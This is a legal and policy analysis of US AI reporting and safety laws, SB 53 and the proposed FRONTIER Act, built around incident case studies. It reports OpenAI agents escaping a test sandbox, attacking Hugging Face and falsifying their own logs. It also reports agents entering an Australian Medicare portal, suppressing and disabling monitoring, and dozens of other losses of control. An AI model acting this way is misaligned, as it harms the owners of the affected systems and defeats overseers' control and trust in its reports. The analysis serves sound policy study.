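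OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

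The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not seem ambiguous to him.

The dispute shows that the law has some benefit. Without SB 53, OpenAI could have ignored its framework without risking a fine, and the Midas Project could only have accused it of breaking a promise. But OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. If a developer can narrow its framework by "clarifying" it in a safety report, it may be able to avoid the duty to publish and justify a material change. A court could reject that approach, but only if someone brings a case.

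The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December, there is no known suit or penalty under SB 53's enforcement clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction, since it came from an outside group that compared two public documents. Outsiders cannot use this method to check a promise about what happens inside the company.

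### The Hugging Face intrusion

Even less is public about incident reports. SB 53 keeps them confidential, and the first anonymized state summary is not due until 2027, so nobody outside the government and the companies knows how many California has received. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

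The committee held the hearing because of an intrusion the previous month involving about 700 OpenAI agents. The agents left an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried it out.

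Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He is clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control and unauthorized access to model weights count only if they cause death or injury, and the third kind requires a catastrophe, which the damage came nowhere near. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in a September 2025 analysis of SB 53 that late amendments had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

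It is less clear whether the fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, applies. The law excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and some of the agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to an independent report that Mission Local describes. California could argue that the test was not designed to provoke this deception, but it would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company without human direction is fairly good evidence of that risk, but OpenAI could reply that the false log entries themselves added little to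 it.

A later disclosure may fit the clause better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If that happened in ordinary use, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Any report OpenAI made to California about it would be confidential.

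The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, a category it does not limit to cases of injury. The bill does not define that term, but even a narrow reading should cover this attack. That is because, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

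OpenAI must have had good reason to believe by 21 July that its models were responsible, so the bill's 72-hour deadline would have fallen no later than 24 July. The report would have gone to the Commerce Department and any state attorneys general who had opted in, but not directly to the public. OpenAI also told Bloomberg, according to KQED, that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. In this case, OpenAI's voluntary public announcement was faster and more open than the bill would have required. However, Hugging Face had already revealed the attack, and OpenAI might have been less forthcoming about one that nobody else had noticed.

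### The Australian Medicare portal

The second case is closer to that situation. In June 2026 OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report, because the access caused no injury or catastrophic damage. The deception clause would apply only if the agents had hidden what they were doing from OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Poor monitoring could just as easily explain the delay in discovering the access. Under the FRONTIER Act, the access would probably count as a loss of control if the agents went beyond what OpenAI had authorized.

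The table applies both deadlines to the two incidents. The ranges for the Medicare portal allow for any date of discovery in August.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | July 2026 | June 2026 |
| When OpenAI knew | By 21 July | August |
| When OpenAI disclosed it | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to the government |
| Reportable under SB 53? | No, according to the state | Almost certainly not |
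| SB 53 deadline if it had applied | 5 August at the latest | Between 16 August and 15 September |
| Reportable under the FRONTIER Act? | Probably | Probably, if the agents exceeded their authority |
| FRONTIER Act deadline | 24 July at the latest | Between 4 August and 3 September |
| Who would receive the report | SB 53: Office of Emergency Services. FRONTIER Act: Commerce and state attorneys general who opt in | Same |

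If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and had covered the Medicare incident, a report on 10 September would have been between 7 and 37 days late, with a maximum penalty of between $7 million and $37 million. Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, the same report would have been on time if OpenAI had discovered the access on or after 26 August. Neither law would have required OpenAI to notify Australia, because neither requires developers to notify the owners of systems their models enter.

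The larger delay came before either reporting period would have begun, because OpenAI took at least a month, and perhaps three, to discover the access. A shorter reporting deadline would not reduce that delay, and it could make a careless company reluctant to look for old incidents. Searching for them can also be expensive. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for unauthorized activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by the end of September and expected that the review might take months.

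OpenAI carried out that search after the Hugging Face attack became public. Other developers have disclosed incidents too, but Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* noted that companies often did so weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the incidents. On 16 September OpenAI published a new disclosure policy and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This commitment is broader than what SB 53 requires, but it is voluntary and OpenAI could narrow it later.

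### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for information about other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. Reuters called it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

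Bonta based the case on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, rather than on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part. But the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. Bonta may have doubted that he could prove a violation of SB 53. He may also have cared more about what he can seek under the general laws, including an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

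The savings clause in section 9 of the FRONTIER Act protects generally applicable state laws from preemption, so it should still allow suits like Bonta's even if California could no longer enforce its own reporting rules. OpenAI might argue, however, that a court order telling it how to test models would interfere with the federal scheme.

The investigation also produced information that SB 53 had not made public. OpenAI has acknowledged to Bonta's office more than 80 losses of control over agents it was testing, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and many may have been minor. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report any of them as a loss of control only if someone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required it to report each one, and a company that had itself called these events losses of control would find it hard to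 defend a narrow reading of the term.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and concludes that California needs to ensure companies report enough information about serious incidents. The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, prefers the law's light approach because it builds rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That aim is reasonable, but agents escaping their developers' control is now a demonstrated risk, and the state's definition of a reportable incident excludes most such escapes. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". California could exclude trivial incidents without waiting for an injury, for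 example by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside organization's systems without permission. OpenAI itself asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

### Whether an earlier report could have prevented the July attack

Mission Local reported that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The complaint alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty had been in force and the May activity had counted as a loss of control, Commerce might have received a report at least a month before the attack.

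It is hard to say what would have happened next. Under the bill, Commerce could not have subpoenaed OpenAI's records, and it could have restricted the models only if they posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult to show from some irregular activity in a test. Confidentiality would have made it harder to warn Hugging Face. OpenAI already had the information that would have gone into the report, but that did not prevent the attack.

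The strongest argument for earlier reporting is that an official who saw reports from several companies might have recognized a common problem. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations. Three similar reports in the spring might have persuaded Commerce to issue a general warning about testing environments, without naming anyone. But no office was collecting such reports, so the events of 2026 cannot show whether officials would have noticed the pattern or companies would have heeded a warning.

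The outside reviews do not settle the question either. OpenAI gave access to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether it had acted appropriately on what it knew. Those facts would show whether a warning in May could have changed anything, and they may come out in Bonta's lawsuit.

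## What a reporting standard leaves undecided about safety

The federal proposals mostly concern what developers must disclose. Critics object that disclosure does not settle how safe a model has to be, and that preemption could stop anyone else from settling it. In steps, the objection is:

1. A federal standard takes over disclosure from the states.
2. The standard does not say how safe a model must be.
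3. The states may no longer regulate how developers build models.
4. So nobody sets a safety obligation.

Much of this criticism began with the June draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that states could still regulate the use of AI but could no longer regulate its development, and critics consider development more important for safety. According to Roll Call, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the draft would turn states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum.

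The argument has a gap, because courts can also set safety obligations by making careless companies pay for the harm they cause. Its conclusion follows only if federal law would also block lawsuits over that harm. Its other steps hold for only some proposals.

| | Takes over disclosure? | Leaves the level of safety open? | Bars state rules on development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC reporting standard | Yes, if the FCC had the authority | Yes | Only rules that conflict with it |
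| White House framework | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, on the sponsors' reading | Partly | Not expressly |

An FCC standard would not set how safe a model must be, because Executive Order 14365 directs the FCC to consider only a reporting and disclosure standard. A state could then set the level of safety itself. A developer can file federal reports and also obey a state ban on releasing dangerous models, so the two rules would not ordinarily conflict.

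The objection best fits the White House framework, which calls for Congress to preempt state laws on AI development and keep the national standard "minimally burdensome". That leaves little room for a general limit on risk.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. Section 9 lists disclosure, audits and incident reports but not safety obligations, so a state could still try to ban the release of dangerous models. Trahan's planned floor would make that easier by preserving state laws that are more protective. Several parts of the bill also go beyond disclosure.

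### Frameworks and compliance audits

Under the bill text that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, a large frontier developer would have to follow its own framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could use the minimum requirements for frameworks to demand more detail, but probably not to set the level of risk at which a developer must add safeguards.

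An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, as in Illinois.

The U.S. attorney general and any state attorneys general who had opted in could sue over a broken promise, but section 4 entitles them to see only the redacted audit report. The Under Secretary would receive the full text under the bill's general rule on redactions and could perhaps share it with them. It would be simpler for Congress to give the attorneys general the same access.

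These duties cover conduct as well as disclosure, but the company still writes most of the standard. Under the bill, independent verification organizations (IVOs) would judge that standard, but only the very large developers would have to hire them.

### The test of acceptable risk

An IVO would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

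Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its cost, so the model passes if the probability is below 2%. An assessor who estimated the probability at 0.5% would calculate an expected loss of $5 billion and pass the model, while one who estimated it at 5% would calculate $50 billion and fail it. No established method can show which estimate is right, because there is no record of such catastrophes to count.

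Even with agreed numbers, the test would be fairly lenient. Suppose the probability is 0.5% and a $100 million safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 billion, 25 times its cost, but the developer already passes the test without it. Negligence law can require more. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under that approach, the developer should have added the safeguard.

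The test also allows more risk from a more useful model. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits could carry ten times the catastrophic risk of the model in the example and still pass. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks too, but the patient who takes a drug usually receives the benefits and bears the risks. With a frontier model, customers and shareholders might get most of the benefits while people who never used it died in a pandemic it had helped to cause. Congress could address this by capping the risk allowed, whatever the benefits.

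The bill leaves much of the judgment to the IVO. To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. Commerce would also set minimum requirements for assessments, but two IVOs could still use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same model.

The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, so a lenient IVO might attract more clients. Section 4 forbids a developer from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. Section 5, on IVOs, has no such ban, though Commerce must write conflict-of-interest rules and could include one in them.

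The main penalty an IVO would face for a bad assessment is losing its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified failed the test, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This would give IVOs a good reason to report problems, perhaps too many. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model, except over death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct.

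### Whether a developer must make the recommended corrections

An IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If it found a weakness, the process would run as follows:

1. The IVO recommends the corrections needed to reach an acceptable level of mitigation.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about them.
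3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, together with the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

The bill does not plainly require the developer to make the corrections. The penalty clause in section 5 covers failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a report and making a material misrepresentation in the report to Commerce. It does not cover rejecting a recommendation or failing the test of acceptable risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes that test as "the benchmark for IVO assessment", which is consistent with reading it as a standard for assessors to apply rather than a duty on developers.

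Other wording suggests a duty to take corrective action. Section 5 refers to "corrective action obligations", and under section 3 the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But only IVOs hold licenses, so the section 3 rules may be meant for them. Even if Commerce wrote a rule requiring developers to make corrections, the penalty clause does not mention violations of Commerce's rules.

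A developer could therefore probably respond that it disagreed with a recommendation and would do nothing, without facing a penalty. Falsely claiming to have fixed the problem would carry more legal risk. If the developer honestly promised a fix and later dropped the plan, the IVO would have to tell Commerce within seven days of determining that the developer's earlier account was no longer accurate.

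Publicity might still persuade a developer to act, but the bill limits what the public would learn. The developer would have to publish the IVO's report, with redactions that could cover "risk-prevention mechanisms". It would not have to publish its own response or the IVO's opinion of that response. The public could therefore learn that the IVO had recommended a correction without learning that the developer had refused to make it.

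Commerce might be able to close the gap by using its power over frameworks to require that the largest developers commit in them to making an IVO's corrections. A developer that refused a correction would then violate its own framework, which section 4 does penalize. A developer might challenge this requirement as going beyond what the bill says about frameworks. Congress could avoid that dispute by adding a duty to make the corrections, with a right of appeal for a developer that thinks the IVO is wrong.

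### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could allow the developer to continue only if it used specified safeguards. This is the bill's clearest power to require a safety measure, but each order would apply to one developer and would expire.

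A provisional order would last up to 45 days. If the Secretary served one on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary would have to rule on a request made that day by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, so the Secretary would have about five days to replace it with a final order. A final order issued on 14 April would last 90 days, until 13 July. Each renewal could last up to 90 days and would require the Secretary to make a new finding of imminent risk.

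No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of work before a judge considered whether the Secretary had been right. This gives the Secretary considerable power, though a short delay may be reasonable if the danger is real.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition could cover any model that poses a catastrophic risk today, even if the harm might be years away. The Secretary could then act on almost any serious failing an IVO found. But another provision requires IVOs to refer a failing to the Secretary within 72 hours only when it poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which implies that some failings do not. A court would probably require something close to an emergency.

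If so, the government would have little power over a model that failed the IVO's test without posing an immediate danger. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings or see whether the developer had made the corrections, but Commerce could not order the developer to withdraw the model just because its expected risks exceeded its benefits.

The Secretary would not have to act in an emergency either. The bill requires an IVO to refer the matter for "consideration" but sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the Secretary to explain a refusal. It would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so no other agency could restrict the model on that ground if the Secretary declined to.

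### Whether injured people could still sue

Courts could impose a safety obligation where regulators do not, since they can find a company negligent even if it broke no reporting rule. Two Supreme Court cases suggest that the FRONTIER Act would not preempt most such negligence suits.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, sued cigarette companies. A 1969 federal law prescribed a warning label and barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. The Court held that the law preempted the claim that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims that the companies had lied about the dangers or broken express promises.

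Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new obligations on developers in its three subject areas. Suppose a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, and the victims' families sued the model's developer. The families might argue that the developer should have warned the public about the model's abilities. This claim resembles the one that failed in *Cipollone*, because it would impose a duty to disclose catastrophic risk. They could also argue that the developer should not have released the model without better safeguards. That claim concerns the developer's conduct, which is not one of the subject areas listed in section 9.

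The savings clause helps with both claims because it protects generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as negligence law. Section 9 therefore probably would not block even the families' claim about warnings. But the clause limits only how courts read "this section". As *Geier* showed, a court can still find a lawsuit preempted because it obstructs a federal scheme, even when the statute has a savings clause.

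*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is the better guide to that question. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, in a way that let it enter an artery. She argued that Wyeth should have warned more strongly against that method. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the label, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favor. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's approval, and the Court did not think Congress had meant the agency's review to replace state lawsuits.

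A frontier developer would have even more freedom than Wyeth. It could add a safeguard or delay a release at any time, because the bill requires no federal approval of models. The developer might reply that Congress had chosen to allow models whose benefits outweigh their risks, and that a jury should not overrule an IVO's judgment. That argument resembles the one that succeeded in *Geier*, where federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. But the FRONTIER Act gives IVOs immunity from most lawsuits and gives developers none, which suggests that Congress would expect people to sue developers.

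Lawsuits might also give an IVO's recommendations some of the force that the bill does not. A jury would probably judge a company harshly if it had rejected a recommended correction shortly before the uncorrected weakness led to deaths. The victims' families could seek the full assessment through discovery, since the developer would have to keep an unredacted copy for at least five years.

Lawsuits would deter ordinary carelessness better than risks that could kill thousands of people. A court usually acts after someone has suffered harm, and after a terrorist attack, a developer would argue that the terrorist, not the company, caused the deaths. The threat of damages also weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. A developer worth $50 billion has little financial reason to worry about the other $950 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

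### The voluntary review of new models

While Congress debates these bills, the administration has relied on voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order asks companies to let the government examine powerful new models before releasing them. The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

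The review focuses on cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency administers its classified benchmarks. By May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Five leading developers had agreed to give it early access. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the case when it describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

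The order explicitly gives the government no power to require a license or clearance for a new model, so a company could skip the review or release a model that did badly in it. Outsiders may not be able to tell if a company has done either. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized the review framework but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

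The review could still have binding effects. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the disclaimer does not mention export controls, and that a model the government designates for its advanced cyber abilities would be a strong candidate for them. That could make a company hesitate to volunteer. Export controls would also limit access to a model abroad without making it safer for people in the United States.

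A review before release can catch a dangerous ability that the developer missed, particularly if the government has classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. It is less useful for risks that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review before public release could easily have come too late.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it created no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

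- controls within the company to monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's signatories agreed to fix problems that their reviewers identified, whereas the FRONTIER Act does not clearly require a developer to follow an IVO's recommendations. The signatories also agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This commitment is close to a safety obligation because it describes a result and not just a procedure.

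But the accord sets no penalty for failing to deliver that result. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company could choose an undemanding evaluator. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh given the promise of outside evaluation, but each company would still decide how to carry out that promise.

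The accord may matter more if someone enforces it indirectly. If a company publicly claimed to have working controls when it knew it did not, it might violate consumer protection law or California's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Congress could cite that statement and ask why companies should object to a penalty for breaking promises they have already made.

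### Whether disclosure should come first

Supporters of a disclosure rule argue that a safety obligation would be premature. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, or how likely it is to escape its developer's control. A limit enacted in 2027 might be obsolete by 2028, and companies might train models to pass the official test without making them safer. In the meantime, reports would give regulators evidence for a better rule.

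Anthropic made this case in a July 2025 proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It argued that agreeing on safety standards and evaluation methods could take months or years, and that rigid government standards would quickly become outdated. In the meantime, it wanted the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. The company's more recent draft bill, which would preempt some state laws, would also require developers to test their models.

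There is also a political case for this order. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing, Saxena reported. He thought this part of the debate could move quickly. A bill that waited for agreement on acceptable risk might not pass for years, and most states would have no frontier law in the meantime.

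OpenAI proposed a more detailed sequence in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026). Under the proposal, Congress would build on the three state frontier laws by requiring safety frameworks, annual audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Developers would also have to use "appropriate safeguards" and explain why any remaining risk was appropriately managed. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release.

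CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if the center missed its deadline. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the plan would require developers to disclose publicly how they had responded to an evaluation. OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harm, so it would leave some role for lawsuits.

OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that "regulate the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework is in place. This is broader than section 9 because it seems to cover a state ban on releasing dangerous models. The company writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the safeguards. Yet under its plan, states could not set a limit on these risks, the federal evaluator could not enforce one, and developers would keep the final decision on release.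 The critics' objection applies more to this plan than to the FRONTIER Act.

OpenAI's incident-reporting proposal covers incidents "involving deployed models". That would exclude the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of the blueprint, argues that the blueprint lists obligations that have to be met in sequence, and that its evaluations, audits and comparable transparency reports all depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. This also weakens the wider case for disclosure, because if each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, years of reports may not give regulators the comparable evidence they need to write a safety rule. Disclosure would work better as a first step if Commerce standardized some of the tests from the start.

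Safety groups mainly worry that the second step will never come. Brad Carson of ARI objected that section 9 would limit the states permanently, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor OpenAI's plan sets a date for a federal limit on risk. The case for waiting is much stronger without preemption, because a state could then try a safety rule and other governments could learn from the result. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reporting together with AI liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

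Safety science is immature, so if regulators cannot tell whether a model has a 0.5% or a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer probably cannot either. The developer must still decide whether to release the model. If regulators wait for better measurements, that decision stays with the company that profits from the release.

Some safety obligations could be enforced without better measurements. An investigator does not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to establish whether a company's agents broke into another organization's systems. Congress could turn the accord's promise about such break-ins into a legal duty now, with penalties for developers that fail to take reasonable precautions, and wait to set a limit on bioweapons risk until the tests improve.
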